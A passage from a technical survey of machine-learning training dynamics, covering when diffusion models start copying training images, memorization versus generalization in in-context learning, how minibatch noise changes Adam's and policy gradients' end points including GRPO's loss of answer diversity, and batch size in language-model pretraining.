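where the expectation is over z. Training draws new noise at every step, so the noise is unlimited and only the images are finite. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of what it predicts to be noise, while σ falls from about 1 to about 0.

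The exact minimizer of this loss estimates the clean image as a weighted average of the training images, Σ wᵢxᵢ. The weights add up to 1 and are proportional to

exp(−‖u − ρxᵢ‖²/(2σ²))

At small σ, almost all of the weight goes to the training image nearest to u. Generation ends at small σ, so a model that reached the minimum would only reproduce training images. According to *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025), such a model can avoid this only if the size of the dataset grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

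Suppose, for example, that each image is a single number from a standard Gaussian distribution, and that the training set consists of 1 and −1. For a noisy input u = 0.2, the best estimate of the clean number is ρu with unlimited data and tanh(ρu/σ²) with the two examples:

| Noise level σ | Unlimited data | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

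The two optima nearly agree at high noise. At low noise, the finite-data optimum jumps from −1 to 1 as u crosses zero, while the infinite-data optimum changes gradually. Networks tend to learn smooth functions before sharp ones, and Bonnaire and colleagues think this is why they start copying training images only late in training. All the labels are correct, so fitting the training set perfectly does harm only because the set contains so few images.

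### When copying starts

Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They used U-Nets, a standard convolutional design, with 1 to 16 million parameters, and trained them using SGD with momentum and batches of up to 512 images. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

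For a model with 4 million parameters, image quality leveled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of dataset size. The model started copying training images at about 300n steps, where n is the number of training images. With 1,024 training images, none of the generated images were copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were at 1.62 million. With fewer than roughly 330 training images, copying starts before quality levels off.

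In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, the onset of copying depends on the number of steps relative to n, not on how often training has used each image. At a batch size of 512, repetition could also explain the onset, because 300n steps use each image about 150,000 times for any n above 512, far more often than language-model pretraining repeats text. But they also trained with full batches on 128 to 512 images, so that every step used every image once. The time to copying was still proportional to n, so images in larger datasets needed more repetitions before the model copied them.

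Doubling the network's width halved the training time needed both to generate good images and to start copying training images. The window between the two is therefore shorter in wider networks, but the ratio of the two times is the same.

Most developers train diffusion models with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, rather than plain SGD. Bonnaire and colleagues tried Adam only on eight-dimensional synthetic data. Both times were much shorter there, but the time to copying was still proportional to n. The 300n figure is therefore specific to one setup, but the proportionality seems more general. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that a second group independently found the same law. It also argues, from which minima are stable, that large learning rates can prevent memorization. Like the 2/η threshold,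 this argument restricts where training can settle, not what the model does along the way.

### Why the delay grows with the dataset

Bonnaire and colleagues reproduce the two times in a solvable model, a two-layer network with p hidden units whose first layer stays fixed at its random initial weights. Gaussian vectors with d entries take the place of images. Training is gradient flow on the empirical loss, and n, p and d go to infinity in fixed proportion. Because only the last layer is trained, the gradient-flow equation is linear and splits into separate directions, each with its own rate, as in the linear regression of the previous section.

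When p is much larger than n, and n is much larger than d, two groups of directions matter. About d directions have large eigenvalues that don't depend on n. Training and test loss fall together while the network learns these. About n other directions have eigenvalues smaller by a factor of order n/d, so the network takes about n/d times as long to fit them. Fitting them lowers the training loss but raises the test loss.

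The second group plausibly belongs to individual images. Each image contributes only 1/n of the loss, so the pull toward anything specific to that image weakens as the dataset grows, no matter how often training uses the image. This would also explain the full-batch result.

### Overfitting without copying

The solvable model's linear law is about the loss, and a diffusion model can overfit its loss without copying anything. In August 2026, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, separated the two. They study a kernel method, which describes very wide networks in the kernel regime, with n proportional to d. Under gradient flow on the empirical loss, training has three phases:

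- By a training time of order d, the model has learned how the data vary in different directions, and the test error reaches its minimum.
- Over times that are larger powers of d, the training loss goes to zero. The model fits a narrow bump around each training image, but on a typical new input it treats the whole of u as noise.
- Only after times longer than any power of d does it reach the exact minimizer and copy.

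Suppose the pixels are uncorrelated with variance 1 and σ = 0.2. The best predictor for unlimited data has a squared error of 0.96 per pixel, and always predicting zero noise gives 1. In the second phase the model predicts u/σ = z + (ρ/σ)x, so its error is (ρ/σ)² = 24. The exact minimizer subtracts an unrelated training image from u before dividing by σ. The difference between two unrelated images has twice the variance of one, so the error doubles to 48. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise finds that the test loss of an overfitted model explodes as σ goes to zero, and that early stopping prevents this.

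The order of these events probably carries over to real networks, but the time scales don't. In the U-Nets, copying followed overfitting after a modest lag. The kernel model also generates at most a Gaussian approximation to the data, so it could never produce a convincing face. The proof about what it generates covers training only up to the onset of overfitting.

A diffusion model may start copying its training data before a count of copies detects it. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) finds that models trained on synthetic data built from hierarchical rules reproduce fragments of training examples before any whole example. The 0% that Bonnaire and colleagues measured at 190,000 steps therefore rules out copies of whole faces but not of parts.

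### Two predictors for in-context regression

*In-context learning* is a trained model's ability to work out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. It is best known from transformers, the architecture behind language models. In the usual test case, a task is a vector β with d random Gaussian entries. A prompt contains L examples with yᵢ = β·xᵢ plus noise of variance σ², followed by a new input x, and the model must predict β·x. During training, every β comes from a fixed pool of T tasks. Each prompt is new, so training is one-pass and only the number of tasks is finite.

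Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, give both optimal predictors. The best one for the pool compares the prompt with every stored task βₜ and predicts

Σ wₜ(βₜ·x) / Σ wₜ, where wₜ = exp(−Σᵢ(yᵢ − βₜ·xᵢ)²/(2σ²))

The best one for all possible tasks is ridge regression on the examples in the prompt:

β̂·x, where β̂ = (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ

The first formula has the same structure as the minimizer of the diffusion loss, with tasks in place of images. Suppose d = 1, the pool contains the tasks 1 and −1, and a prompt has 16 examples of a new task, 0.2, with every xᵢ equal to 1 or −1. If σ² = 0.25 and we ignore the noise in the labels, the ridge regression estimate of the task is 0.197. The memorizing predictor's estimate is 1.00, because the prompt is about 10¹¹ times as likely under task 1 as under task −1.

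The memorizing predictor minimizes expected loss on prompts from the pool, yet transformers trained on these prompts often end up close to ridge regression.

### How many tasks are enough

Raventós and others found in 2023 that transformers memorize the training tasks when the pool of tasks is small and infer new tasks when it is large enough. Turnbull and Simon found the same transition in a simpler network with a fixed random first layer. With d = 8 and L = 15, the network's error on new tasks followed that of the memorizing predictor up to about 4 training tasks, then moved toward that of ridge regression until about 64.

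*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models a transformer's output as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one, to explain when the transformer switches between them. The weight on the memorizing predictor rises as evidence accumulates during training that it has the lower loss, and falls with its complexity, which grows with the pool of training tasks. With three fitted parameters, this model matched transformers' predictions almost perfectly throughout training in regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns.

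The account also predicts that the time until a transformer moves away from the general solution grows faster than linearly with the size of the pool. A larger pool is harder to store, and storing it helps less because the two predictors become more alike. For example, if the difficulty grew like the pool size T and the gain per prompt shrank like 1/T, doubling the pool would quadruple the time. In the diffusion experiments, doubling the dataset only doubled the corresponding time.

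*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines the circuits that two-layer transformers learn when trained on sequences from K Markov chains, which are ten-state random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The transformer generalizes by developing an *induction head*, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt and looks up what followed them. Memorization uses a different circuit that identifies the chain and retrieves its stored probabilities. Two thresholds separate the outcomes.

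With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer memorizes and never develops the induction head. This threshold depends on how fast the transformer learns the induction head relative to how fast it memorizes. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by supplying the identity of the chain, it rose tenfold. At 94 chains, some of the 64 runs with different random seeds formed the head early, while the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

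Above about 7,000 chains, the transformer apparently never memorizes, because it lacks the capacity to store and retrieve so many. Between the lower threshold and this one, it generalizes first and memorizes later, after a delay roughly proportional to (7,000 − K)⁻², where K is the number of chains. By that formula, the delay is 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. The upper threshold is less certain than the lower one because Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from delays at smaller K, and a second method gave about 5,000.

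The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew regression tasks from a cap on a ten-dimensional sphere and varied both the width of the cap and the pool size, from 4 to 2,048 tasks. Small pools led to memorization. Transformers trained on larger pools from a narrow cap could infer any task inside the cap but none far outside it. When the pool was large and the cap reached at least about 120° from its center, they could infer tasks anywhere on the sphere.

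### Why generalization can be temporary

Singh and others reported in 2023 that in-context learning can appear during training and later vanish. Turnbull and Simon derive this *transience* for kernel regression, which learns the low-degree polynomial parts of a function from few examples and the high-degree parts from many. They break the memorizing predictor into such parts:

- The part of degree one applies the average task of the pool to x, whatever the prompt contains.
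- The part of degree three is roughly proportional to (Σ yᵢxᵢ)·x, which estimates the prompt's own task.
- The higher parts depend on finer statistics of the pool, such as its skewness, and pull the estimate toward stored tasks.

For long prompts, ridge regression is nearly the same as the degree-three part. A learner that has learned this part therefore generalizes, and learning anything more about the pool makes it worse on new tasks. Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization here is underfitting. In a simulated network with fixed random features, the error on new tasks fell until about a million prompts and rose again after about ten million.

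If this is right, the shape of the pool should matter more than its size. To test this, they trained a network on just four tasks in three dimensions, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that their mean is zero and their variance is equal in every direction. The network generalized almost perfectly and had not memorized the four tasks after a billion prompts.

They then trained 12-layer transformers with Adam on pools of 256 tasks that had the same mean and covariance but different fourth-order statistics. Transformers trained on an ordinary random pool memorized it earliest. Those trained on a pool with 30% of the usual fourth-order deviation from a Gaussian memorized it later, and those trained on a pool with no such deviation did not memorize it during the experiment. Random pools look more Gaussian as they grow, so in most experiments the size of the pool and the shape of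 its distribution change together.

Transience doesn't require a race between circuits, because it can occur in a network with fixed features, which has no circuits to form. But Gibson and colleagues' interventions are good evidence that such a race sets the lower threshold in their transformers. Turnbull and Simon's theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and neither study used natural language.

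Much of the theory of in-context learning replaces the transformer's attention with a linear version. Turnbull and Simon point out that this version cannot represent the memorizing predictor, so it can never show transience, but it can still overfit individual prompts. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves gradient flow exactly for such a model with 110 parameters, trained on P prompts that each have their own task. With P = 10, the training loss goes almost to zero while the test loss rises, whereas with P = 100 both losses fall. Earlier analyses of gradient flow assumed unlimited prompts, so they could describe only the second case.

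*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear attention that adding distinct tasks to the training pool can even raise the test error if the test tasks vary mainly in directions that matter little in training.

### Where a theorem about unlimited data goes wrong

Gibson and colleagues suggest that the two systems follow a common pattern, and the figures for the best-studied case of each bear this out:

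| | Faces, U-Net with 4 million parameters | Markov chains, two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing starts first | below about 330 images | below about 94 chains |
| Time until the model generalizes | about 100,000 steps for any n | the same for any K above 94 |
| Time until it memorizes | about 300n steps | grows steeply toward 7,000 chains |
| Too much data to memorize | not yet located | above about 7,000 chains |

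The last entry for faces may not be far off. With 32,768 images, 300n is 9.8 million steps, but training and test loss were still close after 11 million.

The amount of data determines whether and for how long the model generalizes, and training time determines whether a particular run is still generalizing. A theorem about unlimited images would describe the model trained on 1,024 faces reasonably well at 190,000 steps and badly at 1.62 million. A theorem about the exact minimizer, which produces only copies, would be wrong at 190,000 steps, and even at 1.62 million about half of the generated images were not copies. For 50 Markov chains, a theorem about unlimited chains would predict an induction head that never forms. Gradient flow on the finite dataset does better because it includes both generalization and later memorization, as it does for the wide two-layer networks that learn the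 signal long before they fit the noise.

A theorem that training reaches the population optimum can also be too pessimistic. Goddard and colleagues drew a new task from the cap for every prompt, so the training data was unlimited. The optimal predictor for that distribution gives no probability to tasks outside the cap, so such a theorem would predict failure there. With a cap of 120° or more, the transformers handled tasks on the far side of the sphere about as well as those they had trained on, which was possible only because they had not reached the optimum.

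## How sampling changes the end point of Adam and of policy gradients

Under plain SGD, a random batch gives the exact gradient on average, so noise changes the end point only through effects that build up over many steps or many dimensions. Adam and policy gradients, which developers use on language models, are more sensitive to sampling. Adam divides the gradient by its recent size, and the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Policy gradients train a model on its own sampled answers, so one random draw affects which answers it samples next.

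### Adam divides by a different average

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient g and one of g². Each step moves the parameter by

−η · (average of g) / √(average of g²)

If the gradients are exact and change slowly, this ratio is close to g/|g|. Every parameter then moves by about η per step, regardless of the size of its gradient.

Suppose two training examples have gradients 3 and −1 in the first coordinate and 1 and 1 in the second. The average gradient is 1 in both coordinates, so full-batch Adam moves equally in both. If Adam instead uses one example at a time and averages g² over many steps, the average of g² is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. Over a pass through the data, the two parameters then move in the ratio 1/√5 to 1, or about 0.45 to 1.

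The first coordinate moves less because its gradient varies between examples. With independent batches of B examples, the variance falls from 4 to 4/B and the ratio becomes 1/√(1 + 4/B), which is 0.71 for batches of 4 and 0.97 for batches of 64. This ratio doesn't depend on the step size η. Over a fixed training time, plain SGD approaches full-batch gradient flow as η shrinks, but Adam with small batches approaches a different flow from full-batch Adam.

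### Which margin Adam maximizes

The difference can change the final solution even in linear classification. If some weight vector w classifies every training example correctly, scaling w up always lowers the logistic loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. If xᵢ is the i-th input multiplied by its label, 1 or −1, then w classifies that example correctly when w·xᵢ is positive. The *margin* of w is its smallest w·xᵢ divided by the size of w. The ℓ2 margin measures size by the Euclidean length of w, and the ℓ∞ margin by its largest absolute weight.

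Gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin, and earlier work showed that SGD does too, at any batch size. Zhang and others proved in 2024 that full-batch Adam instead maximizes the ℓ∞ margin. *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, October 2025) showed that Adam can fail to maximize the ℓ∞ margin when it uses one example per step.

The clearest theorem concerns data in which the entries of each example all have the same absolute value. Each example then adds the same amount to every coordinate's average of g². Adam therefore divides all the coordinates by the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent with a varying step size and converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin. The proof assumes that the loss goes to zero, that training cycles through the examples in a fixed order, and that the step size shrinks at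 a suitable rate.

Baek and colleagues tested this on the four examples (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4). Weights proportional to (19, 13, 11, 5) give the largest ℓ2 margin, and weights of (8, 8, 7, 1) give the largest ℓ∞ margin. Both classify all four examples correctly, but they put the new input (−3, 3, 1, 0) in opposite classes. Adam with one example per step converged to the ℓ2 solution, while full-batch Adam converged to an ℓ∞ solution.

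The end point of per-sample Adam depends on the data. On 10 random Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, it converged to a direction that matched neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ solution but was closer to the ℓ2 solution than full-batch Adam's was. Raising the batch size from 1 to 2, 5 and then all 10 examples moved the result steadily toward the ℓ∞ solution. On a dataset where a single example ends up dominating the loss, per-sample Adam still had an ℓ∞ bias. When only one example matters, the gradient no longer alternates between different examples' directions, so Adam again moves equally in every coordinate.

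For long memory and one example per step, Baek and colleagues describe the limiting direction as the solution of a margin problem whose measure of size depends on the data. An iterative calculation based on this result matched the Gaussian experiment. The prediction failed when they shortened the memory for g², and they have no comparable theory for intermediate batch sizes.

They also prove that Signum, which averages the gradients and then takes the sign, can keep the ℓ∞ preference at any batch size. In the two-example calculation above, the averaged gradient is close to 1 in both coordinates, so Signum moves equally in both. But the averaging has to cover a long stretch of training. In the theorem, the weight on each new gradient must shrink roughly as the inverse square of the number of batches per epoch. A weight of 0.01 was enough in the experiment with 10 examples.

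These results leave out the small constant that practical versions of Adam add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. As training continues, the gradients become so small that this constant dominates the denominator, and Adam then converges to the ℓ2 solution. Which margin describes a real run therefore depends on whether training stops before then. Baek and colleagues suggest that Adam losing its ℓ∞ preference may explain why its advantage over SGD shrinks with small batches, but nobody has yet shown this for language models.

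### Two equally correct answers

A *policy gradient* method samples answers from the model, scores them with a reward, and raises the probability of answers that score well. The simplest version, REINFORCE, samples an answer a with reward r and updates the parameters by ηr∇log π(a), where η is the learning rate and π(a) is the model's probability of giving a.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, both correct with reward 1, and the model gives A with probability p. The expected reward is 1 for every p, so the exact gradient is zero and p never changes.

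With sampling, each update moves the difference between the two *logits*, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Drawing A raises the difference by 2η(1 − p), and drawing B lowers it by 2ηp. The average change is p·2η(1 − p) − (1 − p)·2ηp = 0, but its variance is 4η²p(1 − p), so the split between A and B wanders randomly.

In a continuous diffusion approximation, the walk takes on average about 6/η² steps to go from an even split to 90–10, and about 59/η² to go from an even split to 99–1. With η = 0.1, that is about 600 and 5,900 steps. Halving the step size quadruples these step counts, as with the label-noise drift. The walk slows near the extremes because the model rarely samples the less likely answer, so a long run spends most of its time with nearly all the probability on one answer.

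This wandering happens only if correct answers receive a positive score even when every answer is correct. Many methods subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from each reward. In this example the baseline would be 1, so every update would be zero.

### Fast methods that commit too early

Sampling can make training drift between equally good answers, which doesn't reduce reward, but it can also make training settle on a poor answer. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, found that the methods that are fastest with exact gradients are the most vulnerable to settling on a poor answer.

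The problem studied is a choice between several actions, each with a fixed positive reward and its own logit. With exact gradients, the expected reward under ordinary policy gradient comes within order 1/t of the best reward after t steps. Under the *natural policy gradient*, which adds the step size η times each action's reward to that action's logit, it approaches the best reward exponentially fast.

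With sampling, the natural policy gradient changes only the logit of the sampled action, by ηr/π(a). Dividing by π(a) makes the update correct on average. But because all rewards are positive, sampling any action, even a poor one, makes it more likely.

For example, let two actions have rewards 1 and 0.5, and start both at 50% with η = 1. Sampling the poorer action once raises its probability to 73%, twice in a row to 84%, and five times to 97%. Multiplying its probabilities over an endless run of such samples gives a chance of about 24% that training never samples the better action. With exact gradients, the odds of the better action grow by a factor of about 1.65 at every step.

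Mei and colleagues measure this danger with the *committal rate*. If training samples the same action a at every step, the committal rate is the largest α for which the probability of all other actions, 1 − π(a), shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. It is 1 for the ordinary policy gradient and infinite for the natural policy gradient.

They prove that a method can reach the best action with probability one only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The threshold is 1 because the chance of never sampling an action other than a is the product of π(a) over all steps. This product stays positive if 1 − π(a) shrinks like 1/t², so training can get stuck on a, but it goes to zero if 1 − π(a) shrinks like 1/t, so training eventually samples another action. A low committal rate is not sufficient, since a method that never updates has a rate of zero but doesn't reach the best action.

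Under mild conditions, a method that commits equally fast to the best action and to some worse action cannot both find the best action with certainty and converge faster than 1/t. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards avoids this trade-off, because sampling an action then raises its probability if it is the best one and lowers it otherwise. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the rewards in advance. The variance of the updates is still unbounded with this baseline, so high variance alone doesn't explain the failures.

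A more practical remedy is to run training several times and keep the best run. If each run fails independently with probability ¼, the chance that five runs all fail is about one in a thousand. Mei and colleagues suggest that the trade-off also explains why popular methods such as PPO, which are related to the natural policy gradient, depend so much on the random seed. Their theorems cover only noiseless rewards and unclipped updates, so this explanation is plausible but unproved.

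### How GRPO loses diversity

Many developers train language models on mathematics and code with *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, and an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the answers in a group are correct, none of them affects the model.

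Such training often raises Pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, while lowering Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K is. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, May 2026) traces this to the objective, which gives all correct answers in a group the same credit. It therefore doesn't favor a model that produces several solutions over one that always gives the same solution. The expected update, however, widens any gap between correct answers. If two of them have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the difference between their logits grows on average in proportion to p₁ − p₂.

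This growth doesn't need sampling noise. Add a wrong answer with probability q to the earlier example. Under the exact policy gradient, the logits of A and B rise at rates q·p_A and q·p_B, so the more likely answer gains faster until q reaches zero. Writing θ for the logits, e^(−θ_A) − e^(−θ_B) stays constant, which determines the whole path:

| Wrong answer | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
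| 70% | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| 10% | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| 1% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 97.6% | 2.3% | 43 |

GRPO with small steps also raises each correct answer's logit in proportion to its probability, so on average it follows the same path at a different speed. The exact natural policy gradient would keep the ratio at 2, since it adds the same amount to the logit of every correct answer.

Sampling matters most when the correct answers start out equally likely. The exact gradient keeps them equally likely, but sampling can create a random imbalance that the drift then amplifies. In a small simulation by Lochab and colleagues with three equally likely correct answers at the start, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one. They call the loss of rare answers irreversible, because an answer with a probability far below 1/K seldom appears in a group of K samples. With K = 16, however, an answer with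 a probability of 1% still appears in about 15% of groups, so "slow to recover" is a better description of that case.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) states a stronger theorem for several equally good answers and one bad one: with small enough steps, REINFORCE and GRPO converge to a single good answer with probability one. The proof has a gap for REINFORCE. It requires the odds of a less likely good answer to shrink on average at every step, but when the bad answer is very rare and two good ones are evenly split, a step with η = 0.1 multiplies those odds by e^0.1 or e^(−0.1). The average factor is 1.005, so the odds grow slightly. In the example with only A and B, the difference in logits has zero expected change at each step and the steps are bounded, so the losing answer eventually returns, though this can take extremely long.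 The practical conclusion still holds, since one answer has nearly all the probability most of the time. For GRPO, the systematic drift makes permanent collapse much more plausible.

### Exact and sampled gradients compared

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) uses a comparison to measure the effect of sampling itself. The paper trains a linear classifier on a series of tasks. The classifier has two possible answers, each with six wordings, and the reward depends only on the answer. The paper proves that if the classifier starts with no preference among wordings, the exact policy gradient never creates one.

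A single sampled output does create a preference among the six wordings. If the output earns a reward, the update raises the probability of its wording relative to the other five. At the start, these changes cancel on average, but averaging K samples per input only divides their variance by K and does not remove it. Once a preference exists, the average update follows the exact gradient of the uneven model, so the proof that the wordings stay balanced no longer applies.

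As K increased from 1 to 1,024 in simulations, the amount the classifier forgot about earlier tasks approached the exact-gradient result. Liang and colleagues can compute that result because there are only 12 possible outputs. A language model has far too many possible answers for an exact sum, and it begins reinforcement learning with strong preferences among them. More samples would reduce the noise but not the drift that already favors the likelier answers.

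### Ways to preserve diversity

A common safeguard is a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's distribution over answers moves away from its initial one. Dang and colleagues show that if REINFORCE with this penalty converges, the correct answers keep their initial proportions relative to each other. In the table above, the ratio of A to B would end at 2. The penalty cannot restore diversity that earlier training removed.

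Earlier training can remove much of the diversity in a model's answers. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on worked solutions to mathematics problems and found that Pass@K began to fall early while Pass@1 kept rising. The two can move in opposite directions because Pass@K depends on how success is spread across problems. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its average Pass@1 is 50% and its average Pass@4 is 94%. If it always solves one and never the other, both averages are 50%.

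Their remedy is to average the parameters of an early and a late fine-tuning checkpoint. The averaged model had a higher Pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher Pass@K than the early one. Sampling at a higher temperature didn't achieve both. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached a higher Pass@1 with less data. They leave open whether this works as well in larger models.

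Lochab and colleagues change the reinforcement learning objective to penalize an uneven distribution over correct answers. Their method, UCPO, shifts credit within each group toward the less likely correct answers while keeping the total credit for correct answers the same. A parameter τ sets how much credit moves. With τ = 0.5 and two correct samples whose probabilities are in the ratio 4 to 1, the less likely one gets 65% of the credit instead of half.

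They compared UCPO with GRPO on five sets of mathematics problems, with no KL penalty in either. The averages were:

| Model | GRPO, Pass@1 | UCPO, Pass@1 | GRPO, Pass@64 | UCPO, Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points, while Pass@1 fell by two points for the smallest model and hardly at all for the others. The largest gain over GRPO that Lochab and colleagues highlight, 10 points on the AIME 2024 competition, equals three of its 30 problems. An existing method that gives extra credit for uncertainty came within 0.2 points of UCPO's Pass@64 on the second model, though with a lower Pass@1.

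Pass@64 is also an indirect measure of diversity, since a model that always gives the same correct solution to a problem scores 100% on it. A more direct measure is the share of equations in a correct solution that don't appear in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. That share was 18.2% under GRPO and 21.5% under UCPO, which suggests that UCPO preserves different ways of solving a problem, though the effect is modest.

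## Language-model pretraining with one pass and with many

During *pretraining*, before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Many runs use most of their text only once, so pretraining is the practical case closest to training on unlimited data. But the batches are still finite, and their noise could affect which solution training finds.

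### Small batches in one-pass training

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested this on images and text. They trained a ResNet-18 on synthetic images from CIFAR-5m, a ConvNeXt-T on photographs from ImageNet, and GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on web text from C4. In the one-pass runs, every batch was new, except on ImageNet, where they approximated one pass with ten epochs of randomly cropped and flipped images. The repeated-data runs used 50,000 CIFAR-5m images, 128,000 ImageNet images or about 100 million tokens of C4.

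With repeated data, large batches gave a lower test loss at first, but small batches eventually overtook them. In one-pass training, larger batches had the lower test loss throughout.

These comparisons use equal numbers of steps, so the larger batches also used more data. One set of GPT-2 runs lasted 4,800 steps, which is about 0.6 billion tokens with batches of 64 sequences and 5 billion with batches of 512. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of examples instead, larger batches did worse. They conclude that small batches save computation in one-pass training but don't lead to a better solution.

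### The golden path

Large batches could achieve lower loss than small ones in the same number of steps because they lead to a better region that small-batch runs never reach, or because both follow the same route and noise holds the small-batch run back. To test which explanation holds, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2 with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, then switched to 512 without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, but somewhat later. Switching from 512 to 64 raised the loss, which then followed the small-batch curve.

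Models with the same loss can make different predictions, so they also compared output probabilities on test data. After the switch, the former small-batch model's outputs differed from those of a large-batch model with the same loss about as much as the outputs of two large-batch models with different random seeds differed from each other. Without the switch, the difference was larger. On CIFAR-5m, this also held when all runs started from the same weights.

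Vyas and colleagues call their explanation the *golden path* hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, SGD in natural one-pass settings takes noisy steps along the path of noiseless gradient descent and soon returns to that path when the noise falls. This is a stronger claim than the theorem that one-pass SGD reaches a low population loss, because SGD could reach a low loss by a very different path. The hypothesis is consistent with Corlouer and colleagues' finding that noise in linear networks changes how long the network takes to learn each feature but not the order in which it learns them.

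The hypothesis has several limits:

- It concerns noise, not step size. Both runs used the same learning rate, so the golden path belongs to gradient descent with large steps, which can differ from gradient flow.
- A batch of 64 C4 sequences already contains about 131,000 tokens. The result therefore says little about very small batches, for which Adam can follow a different flow.
- Noise can stall a run completely, as in the earlier example with three-dimensional arrays, where a run may get past the barrier only if the noise falls.
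- Vyas and colleagues acknowledge toy problems in which noise helps training escape sharp minima. They also don't expect the hypothesis to hold for the weights themselves, at least in its simple form.

Nor does it follow that one-pass training needs no regularization. A little weight decay lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m even with fresh data.

If noise only delays training, a sensible schedule would use small batches early, to get many updates from few tokens, and larger ones later. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, report that this works for language models of up to 1 billion parameters. Their schedule enlarges the batch as the parameters move away from their starting values. For the same number of tokens, it reached a lower validation loss than fixed small or fixed large batches, in less than a tenth of the steps that small batches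 needed. They attribute the benefit to gradient noise that grows with distance from the starting values. But they measured that growth by moving untrained models in random directions, so the noise may grow differently during real training.

### What matching outputs can hide

Networks with the same outputs can have different parameters, as in the example with the product ab. The difference matters for language models because developers usually modify them after pretraining. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by Δ from a point where the gradient is nearly zero, the pretraining loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian. A model at a flatter point should therefore forget less of what it learned in pretraining.

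*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie et al., 2022) found that, on simplified datasets, models with the same, lowest possible pretraining loss could differ on later tasks, and that the flattest one did best. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li et al., 2026) found a similar effect in more realistic training, using models with 60 million parameters pretrained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning these models on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining, but by only 0.1 after pretraining with a method that penalizes sharpness. The advantage remained among models with equal pretraining loss. Higher learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretraining loss slightly worse.

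Watts and colleagues varied sharpness and step size but not batch size, which can also matter here, according to *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026). Cattaneo and Shigida calculate that Adam's averaging can push training toward sharper regions and that batch noise can counteract this, depending on how long the averages are. Their experiments, including one-pass pretraining, support the direction of the effect. So the golden path may describe a model's predictions well but miss a difference that appears only after fine-tuning.

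### Batch size when data repeat

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) studied pretraining when text is scarce but computation is plentiful. The main experiments used transformers with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a fixed set of 1 billion tokens with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and sequences of 4,096 tokens.

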